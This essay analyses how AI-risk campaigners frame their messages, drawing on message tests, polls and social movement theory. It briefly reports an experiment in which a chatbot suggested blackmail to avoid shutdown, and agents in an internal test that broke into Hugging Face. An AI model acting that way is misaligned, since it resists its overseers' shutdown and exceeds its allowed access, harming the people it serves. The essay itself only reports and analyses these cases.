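The findings on jobs appear to conflict, since jobs came first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain. Much of the difference may come from the choice of messages. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a message about the environment, so their US test could not show whether it would have beaten jobs. Among the subjects that roughly overlap, the order is the same in both countries: jobs, then children or relationships, then extinction.

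Some of the difference could still be real, and there are at least four candidates for it.

| Difference | United States | Britain | Could it explain the lower rank of jobs in Britain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Choosing the most compelling message | Willingness to act, with a real petition | Yes, if people worry about jobs without seeing them as a political matter |
| Wording | Short messages | Arguments that people spent time reading | Possibly; nobody has tested the same texts in both formats |
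| Date | October 2025 | By March 2026 | Possibly, because protests against data centres grew in between |
| Country | Weaker protection for workers | Stronger protection for workers | Possibly, but Britons also worry about jobs |

A lack of worry is an unlikely explanation. In a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public, seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses (Euronews, 2026).

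The outcome measured is a better candidate explanation, and some of the evidence comes from the American researchers' focus groups. Participants told Trippenbach and colleagues that they cared deeply about their jobs, but few connected this with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Such a person could pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then retrain instead of signing a petition. If this is common, a MaxDiff survey will overstate how well the jobs message mobilises people.

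Data centres are different because the company usually needs permission to build. As the Lab pointed out in Waging Nonviolence, each one requires a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and elected officials can refuse. Residents know whom to write to and by when, which largely removes the doubt Benford's disarmament activists had about whether action could work. The Lab's result may therefore reflect how easily people can picture winning more than how much they value the environment.

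To settle the matter, researchers would have to give people in both countries the same messages, including one on the environment, and record both what people preferred and what they did.

### Anger at whoever decides

For a third British project, Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* (2026), researchers held focus groups, surveyed 2,774 adults and tested five policy messages in real time, a technique in which people typically register approval or disapproval as they listen. Because the messages were about policies rather than dangers, the results can't confirm or contradict extinction's ranking. Approval of a policy also doesn't show that someone would campaign for it.

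The project is more useful for what people said about power. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* summary reports that the British public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. It also describes growing public anger and wariness of letting a handful of Silicon Valley companies shape the country's future. "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire.

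People expressed similar feelings in the American focus groups, where a participant from Illinois complained that "tech bros" saw only dollar signs. In a Gallup poll, Americans who opposed a local data centre cited the lack of community consent as well as water, energy and noise. So people may act when they feel that someone is imposing something on them, and the particular harm may matter less than it seems.

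Nobody has properly tested whether a message about AI risk moves more people to act when it names who is responsible. A researcher could test this by describing the same danger in two ways, as a risk that technology brings and as a risk that named companies are taking without asking anyone. Ketelaars's results on blame suggest that the second description would move more people to act. If so, extinction may have ranked low partly because campaigners so often describe it without saying who is responsible.

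The American survey and the British trial both took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have made the extinction warning more believable. Only a new test can show whether it did, so campaigners shouldn't treat the old rankings as permanent.

### Reasons to lead with extinction anyway

Some campaigners still take the extinction warning to a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to persuade the public that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation, using sponsored posts and partnerships with influencers such as the author Hank Green. The trailer for a documentary on the subject had 5.8 million views on YouTube. The campaigners also supported messages about other concerns. An eight-week fellowship for online creators required 60 percent of their output to be about AI's effects on society, and content about workplace automation counted towards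 that share.

The most straightforward reason for campaigners to lead with extinction is that they believe it is the main danger. A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone, but talks only about chatbots and children because those messages tested better, gives the audience a false idea of their priorities. Even if what they say about children is true, parents who discover the real motive may feel used, and opponents who already call the alarm a "psyop" will have something to quote. Trippenbach and colleagues think the everyday harms are real and want campaigners to connect them with wider reforms, so they aren't recommending deception. But they also want campaigners to keep extinction out of the opening message, so the problem of candour remains.

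A second reason is that a campaign may need to persuade a few hundred officials rather than millions of voters. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay in favour of warning the public, credits the 2023 pause letter with shifting the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered acceptable in politics. The letter didn't bring about a pause, but it plausibly helped put AI risk on governments' agendas, although the sudden success of ChatGPT had the same effect at the same time. The letter is also an odd example for an essay on mass persuasion, because its influence came from famous scientists and executives. ControlAI, a small campaign group, has likewise warned British parliamentarians directly and persuaded more than a hundred of them to support AI safety measures publicly.

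Trippenbach and colleagues reasonably respond that organised interests largely decide an issue when few voters care about it, and that the technology companies are better organised and better funded than their critics. Support from officials is also fragile, as the change of agenda between the Bletchley and Paris summits showed. A minister who had received thousands of angry letters about AI might have hesitated to make that change.

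The average result may also be a poor guide for a group looking for activists. A message that bored nearly everyone but turned one person in 500 into a full-time campaigner would be extremely valuable, yet it would affect only about two people in a sample of 1,063. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community, themselves included. They treat its members as unusual, which may be true, but so are most people who give their lives to a cause.

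They accept that a campaign needn't appeal to everyone. They surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and used statistical clustering to sort them into 20 groups with similar attitudes. They recommend that campaigners focus on two groups whose members are worried about AI and inclined to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and better off, vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations. But the survey took place four months before the message test, so it doesn't show that either group prefers the messages about jobs and children. More than half of the World Guardians worry about AI making decisions in war, so they might well respond to a warning about catastrophe.

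A campaigner could also use several messages instead of choosing one. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that extinction headlines made people less concerned about immediate harms, so combining the two kinds of message should have little downside. No one has tested whether the order matters, for instance whether someone drawn in by worry about a chatbot will later listen to an argument about superintelligence.

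### What kind of rules everyday concerns produce

For people who fear extinction, the most serious objection to messages about everyday harms is that a campaign can succeed without reducing the risk of extinction. In Uruguay, campaigners learned through the courts that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. The project went ahead after Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water, according to Waging Nonviolence. This was a victory for people short of water, but it did not make AI models easier to control, which was never one of the campaign's demands.

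Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a "spillover" from one kind of rule to another. Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which regulators could then also use against larger dangers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one political cause. They call this comparison a heuristic and not a prediction. They also concede that a campaign might stall at age limits and content warnings, which calm the public without giving regulators new capacity. Opponents could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

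How much a law about children's chatbots would also protect against loss of control depends on when its rules apply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so age checks on a public chatbot would have been irrelevant, and an audit before release might have come too late. Whistleblower protection could have helped, since staff knew about the warning signs. A rule that covered models still inside the company would help more, but a campaigner would have to use the argument about loss of control to explain to parents why the law should cover systems that no child can use.

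Trippenbach and colleagues overstate the case when they call mobilisation around everyday harms "necessary", because California passed SB 53 without a mass movement. That law mainly requires disclosure, however. Public pressure may be necessary for rules that cost AI companies more, but neither message test can show that.

The Seismic Foundation wrote its paper with a think tank and the campaign agency Blue State, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* page. Organisations that plan public campaigns have an interest in the conclusion that AI policy needs a well-planned one, so they are likely to reach it. Their conclusion about extinction is somewhat more credible, however, because it runs against the warning that motivated them.

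The Social Change Lab has closer ties to its winning argument. It listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders in a proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations. In the article announcing its results, the Lab encouraged donors to support campaigns against data centres and reported that more than a third of the Fund's 2026 grants went to groups organising around data centres and AI. The Lab's founder previously worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. None of this would affect a properly randomised comparison, but researchers choose which arguments to include and how to word them, and people who have spent years on climate campaigns may write better arguments about the environment than about extinction.

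In the same proposal, the Lab promised practical help for AI safety campaigners and planned a smaller trial, with about 1,600 people and eight conditions. It also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail in a real campaign. Survey participants are already being paid and can sign a petition with one click, while a campaign has to find people, keep their attention and ask them for an evening a week.

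## Who is organised to press the case

People are more likely to give a campaign an evening a week if they already know one another and have something of their own to lose. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald focused on who gives movements time and money. Earlier theorists had mostly explained a movement's growth by how aggrieved people were. McCarthy and Zald assumed that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, provided the movement is well organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite.

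One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Pensioners needed help with medical bills, but it took a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, to organise them. The group did so only after the bill was before Congress and the doctors' association had claimed that older people weren't complaining.

### Believers, contributors and onlookers

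McCarthy and Zald classify people by their relation to a movement and its organisations:

- **Adherents** believe in the movement's goals.
- **Constituents** give an organisation something it can use, such as money, labour or premises.
- **Bystanders** watch without supporting or opposing it.
- **Beneficiaries** would gain directly if the organisation succeeded, whether or not they support it.
- **Conscience constituents** contribute even though they would not gain directly, as white northerners did in the southern civil rights movement.

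An opinion poll can at best count adherents. An organisation has to turn some of them into constituents, and then keep them.

Conscience constituents usually have more to give than beneficiaries, but McCarthy and Zald call them "fickle" because they care about many causes and may switch to another. An organisation that depends entirely on them also has trouble explaining whom it speaks for. William Gamson, who studied a range of American protest groups, thought the distinction mattered less. In his data, groups that campaigned for others succeeded about as often as those that campaigned for themselves.

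### A benefit that everyone shares

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that few people will work for a benefit they would receive anyway. Someone who considers only her own interests will take part if

*πb* + *s* > *c*.

Here *π* is the chance that her contribution changes the outcome, *b* is what that outcome is worth to her, *s* is whatever only participants receive (such as friendship or strike pay), and *c* is what she gives up to take part.

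Suppose a woman believes that a planned data centre would cost her $20,000 in noise and lost property value, and that speaking at the hearing has a one in 200 chance of stopping it. Speaking is then worth $100 to her, and she may also enjoy meeting the neighbours. If she values her own life at $10 million, and one more letter about superintelligence has a one in a billion chance of preventing human extinction, the letter is worth one cent to her.

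If she counts all eight billion lives equally, the same letter is worth $80 million. The numbers are invented, but they may help explain why the extinction frame attracted so many recruits among effective altruists, who try to weigh everyone's interests impartially, and so few among people who don't.

In McCarthy and Zald's terms, everyone alive is a beneficiary of preventing extinction, including the investors who oppose rules on AI. Supporters and opponents therefore both have a stake, and having one doesn't give supporters a shared workplace, parish or street. Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that people belonged to the AI safety community by sharing its concerns and that it had "no card-carrying members (yet)".

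A mass movement can form around a benefit that everyone would share. Nuclear war threatened everyone too, and the disarmament campaigns of the 1980s drew large crowds. Climate campaigners can also work with farmers whose crops fail and families whose homes flood. Movements like these often grow through groups that already exist. McCarthy and Zald point out that Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference relied on such groups to mobilise large numbers of people in the South. People who fear extinction from AI have fewer such groups to turn to, and until recently they could not point to anyone harmed by an AI that had escaped control.

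### What a missing constituency does to a framing contest

A description of AI risk needs people to repeat it. A union organiser describes AI as a threat to jobs at every branch meeting, because that is her work and her members expect it. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has few regular occasions to say so and doesn't belong to an organisation that prompts him to.

Officials can then ignore the frame with little political risk. The French hosts of the 2025 summit moved extreme risks off the top of the agenda without having to worry that a bloc of voters would punish them, whereas a minister who cut farm subsidies would hear from farmers the same week.

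The cause has few ordinary members, so it has to rely on experts as spokespeople and on donors for money. Experts lend it credibility, as the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement did. But relying on experts and donors also makes it easier for opponents to portray the cause as an elite project.

That charge is old. In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) described how American conservatives dismissed left-wing movements by blaming "outside agitators" and outside money for creating the appearance of widespread grievances. They rejected much of this argument but thought it contained "more than a kernel of validity". Paid staff, foundations and mass publicity had taken over much of the work that members used to do, and an "outside agitator" was hard to distinguish from a "community organizer". David Sacks made a recent version of the conservatives' argument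 when he blamed safety advocates, whom he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer), for consumers' negative view of AI.

If ordinary people believe the charge, they have another reason to stay away, and the cause depends even more on its donors. This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Concern and priority in the polls

The clearest evidence of the gap between believing in the danger and acting on it is a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. The other figures in the table can be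 derived from these by subtraction.

| Share of all voters | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of the voters who thought AI likely to end humanity ranked it among their top issues, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Rounding could account for that difference. Most of the voters who ranked AI among their top issues did not think it likely to end humanity.

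One explanation is that people answer such questions without much conviction, since a respondent who really believed that extinction was likely would surely rank it above petrol prices. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs offered another, arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Either way, the 27 percent are very weakly committed, and a campaign could not rely on their support.

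By the autumn, AI looked more important to voters. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, found that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. The share was 54 percent among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34 percent among supporters of Republicans. But respondents could give any number of issues that rating, and 84 percent gave it to the economy. AI came eleventh of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy and slightly ahead of the environment.

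The pollsters asked for different things, so much of the gap between 6 percent in June and 44 percent in October would exist even if they had asked on the same day. The two figures don't show that AI became seven times as important over those months.

Pollsters who repeated a question provide better evidence of an increase. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in one survey but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

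Opinion in Britain moved more slowly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compared a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults with one from October 2023. The share who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 to 52 percent, only slightly more than sampling error could produce.

Some reports show concern about losing control of AI staying near 60 percent, while others show it falling from 67 to 36 percent. A real fall that large would be surprising, because other measures of worry about AI were rising slowly.

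A change of question is a more likely cause. For example, many more people will say they are "somewhat or very concerned" about losing control than will pick it from a list of their main worries. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters word a question, whom they ask and when. They also found few good studies that repeat the same questions over time. The steady figure is therefore more believable, and the fall can't be treated as a trend unless both polls used the same wording. Even a reliable 60 percent would measure only concern, and Jain's results show that concern can coexist with almost no action.

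### Protests, donors and creators

PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, has tried to draw people to street protests. Secondary accounts put its largest protest, in February 2026, at about 300 people. The next month, a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", in a city with a long tradition of protest.

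Some signs had in-jokes about computer chips. One demand, that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did, was sensible but difficult to turn into a chant.

Small protests show how few adherents have become constituents who will give up a Saturday, but they don't prove that a movement is weak, since a few hundred committed people can do a lot of office work. A loose group like PauseAI can also be blamed for people who use its public chat server, though it has little control over who they are and lacks the authority over them that a union has over its members. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

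Advocates who warn about AI risk have found it easier to raise money than to recruit people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to persuade elite institutions that AI might threaten human survival. The spending helped train people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This fits McCarthy and Zald's definition of a professional movement, which raises money from sympathisers but needs few of them to do its work.

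Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Sacks and his allies can use this to argue that safety advocacy serves one company. Some people who fear AI also worry about advocates' ties to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many advocates were too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much.

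The donors avoided publicity because early advocates feared that talking about powerful AI in public would start a race to build it. Transformer noted that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But avoiding publicity also made the advocates' motives harder to judge. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders struggled to trust stated motives that led to the same outcomes as "deliberate power-seeking".

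Several organisations have since turned to the public, mainly by paying to reach audiences that others had built. ControlAI, the British nonprofit that lobbies parliamentarians, received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and its sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

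McCarthy and Zald predicted in 1977 that organisations whose supporters never meet would have to spend more on advertising and receive a less stable income. Their examples were environmental groups that relied on glossy mailings and celebrity endorsements. A viewer of a sponsored video about AI has given nothing, and so is even less attached than someone who answered those mailings. Even the presenter may not believe in the cause. Hank Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

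Advertising can also reward exaggeration. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Sceptics who check the paper may trust the next warning less.

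### Groups with a stake and a meeting place

Other critics of AI are organised in ways that the safety advocates are not. The table compares these groups by where their members meet and what would persuade them to stop campaigning.

| Group | Where members already meet | What would satisfy many of them | Would it make AI easier to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near a planned data centre | Neighbourhoods and planning hearings | Cancelling, moving or redesigning the site | Hardly, unless enough sites fail to slow the training of large models |
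| Parents | Schools and parents' groups | Age limits and safer chatbots | Somewhat, if the law also requires testing and audits |
| Unions and creative workers | Workplaces and union branches | Job protection, pay and control over the use of their work | Indirectly, if their contracts slow the adoption of AI |

Opponents of data centres have the broadest support. Pew found that 61 percent of registered voters dislike it when a political leader backs building data centres near them, and only 8 percent like it. More than two-thirds of those who dislike it say they dislike it "a lot". Republicans are less hostile than Democrats, but 44 percent of them still dislike it and only 14 percent like it. Politicians who ignore these opponents can expect to lose support, which has not happened to any politician for ignoring the risk of extinction.

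But Pew measured attitudes to leaders, and most of that 61 percent will never attend a hearing. The residents who do attend usually oppose a single building. A company can satisfy them by moving to the next county, and its models will be just as powerful. These campaigns would help safety advocates mainly if refusals became so common that developers ran short of computing power, and few residents who complain about noise have that goal.

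Parents can name specific victims, including teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Their interests overlap with those of safety advocates where both want independent testing or want courts to hold companies liable, but only for systems that children use.

Workers are the best organised. Unions collect dues, hold elections and can stop work, and they offer members benefits that outsiders don't get, which Olson called selective incentives. The Writers Guild of America, a union of American screenwriters, went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cited the strike as an early case of organised resistance. He expected more, because AI threatens highly skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He also conceded that current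 protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

Solving the control problem would not resolve the union's complaint, because an AI system that perfectly obeyed its owner could still replace a screenwriter. A good contract could satisfy the writers even if developers kept building systems nobody can control. Unions also disagree among themselves, since construction workers may want the jobs data centres bring.

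These groups therefore share an opponent with safety advocates more than a goal, but that can be enough for them to act together. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed a declaration of AI policy priorities along with Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. Its headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". A union can read the first as a promise about jobs, while a safety advocate can read it as a promise about superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Broad headings make it easier for these groups to sign the same document, but they disagree when somebody has to draft a bill.

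### Whether to build a broader movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that a campaign which takes up everyone's complaints will eventually stop campaigning on extinction risk, and that demands which attract popular support, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. In his view, the safety advocates' main assets are their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could destroy both.

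Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress is bound to deal with AI and that the constituencies organised by then will shape the law. He thinks rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the concentration of power in AI companies, reached a similar view from the ethics side. She said that trying to change government policy would fail "unless power is built from below", and that people need to see AI as something that affects their material lives.

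McCoy has the better account of how legislatures work. But McCarthy and Zald's work supports Leicht's fear. They expected tension and conflict in organisations that bring conscience supporters and beneficiaries together in local chapters. The two kinds of member have different backgrounds and other loyalties, and they disagree about tactics. Early leaders of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, argued about whether to use Black lawyers, who had symbolic value, or white lawyers, who had better training. An AI coalition might have a similar argument about whether a bereaved parent or a computer scientist should testify.

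A coalition of separate organisations avoids some of these problems. A union and a safety group can support the same clause on audits while each remains candid about its motives, because neither has to pretend that chatbots for children are its main concern. But a partner can leave once its own demand has been met. If a union accepts a law that protects jobs and omits audits, the safety group has no way to bring the union back.

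### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They may be the first constituency for the extinction frame that is based in the workplace. The engineers who train the most capable models are few and hard to replace, see one another every day, and know things about the systems that outsiders don't. If they stopped work, the companies would notice sooner than they would notice a petition signed by ten thousand outsiders.

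Employees have already used this kind of pressure in politics. Greg Brockman withdrew his planned second donation to the industry's super PAC after OpenAI's staff protested. Their request was narrower than a call to slow down research, and granting it cost the company itself nothing.

Signing a letter takes little time, and pacing was a demand that employers could accept. Two months later, Dario Amodei published an essay with a similar title, and Sam Altman said he agreed. Employees may have persuaded their chief executives, or the executives may have been moving towards that position anyway. The signatories are not an organisation unless they have elected representatives, a fund or a plan for what to do if management refuses.

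Their interests are also mixed, since many hold shares that will be worth more if their company grows faster. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he resigned from Anthropic, but he also lost his position inside the company. Employees who stay keep their influence but may become less willing to use it. Jedlička imagines AI companies' workers eventually joining their employers in an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the industry, because their livelihoods depend on it. The July letter shows that not all of them had done so by then. If employees refused to work on a particular training run, that would be much stronger evidence of a constituency than a letter, however many people signed it.

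### Evidence against the theory

ControlAI's success in Britain counts against the claim that a cause needs a popular base. More than a hundred parliamentarians publicly supported AI safety measures at the request of a group whose own videos hardly anyone watched. The founders of the AI Safety Institute had no mass movement behind them either.

However, a parliamentarian risks little by signing a statement that most voters agree with. In March 2026 the minister for AI was still saying that the institute needed no extra legal powers. An organisation can evidently gain attention and endorsements by talking to legislators directly, but it is less clear whether it can get a law past a reluctant government that way. A harder test would be whether those parliamentarians vote for a binding bill against their party leaders' instructions.

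The growth of concern in 2026 suggests that events can move people whom no campaign has reached. The break-in at Hugging Face mattered more than it would have if public attention depended on organised groups. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care, and Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it.

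The comparison with abortion also shows how organisation helps a cause. When the court overturned *Roe*, the United States already had large groups on both sides, with members, lawyers and local branches, that could turn anger into votes within months. Someone alarmed by the AI incidents of 2026 had far fewer groups to join. McCarthy and Zald, drawing on the economist Anthony Downs, described how interest in an issue often rises quickly, then collapses when the first attempts at a solution disappoint people. Members who meet regularly are more likely to stay involved after that than people who have only watched a video.

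Safety advocates' lack of a popular base matters less because AI developers don't have one either. Hardly any voters like leaders who support a local data centre, and the industry's super PAC ran advertisements for a candidate that did not mention AI. Both sides therefore consist largely of professionals funded by a few rich donors, and the public leans towards the critics.

Safety advocates need public support more than developers do. Developers avoid new federal duties without anyone's support while Congress is deadlocked, but advocates need a majority in Congress to impose them. The industry's allies lost this advantage only when they needed votes themselves, as in their failed attempt to block state AI laws in 2025.

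Developers could still gain a base of supporters. As more people earn their living from building, running or selling AI, they will have jobs to protect, colleagues to organise with and a reason to write to their representatives. The industry could then call on them as members.
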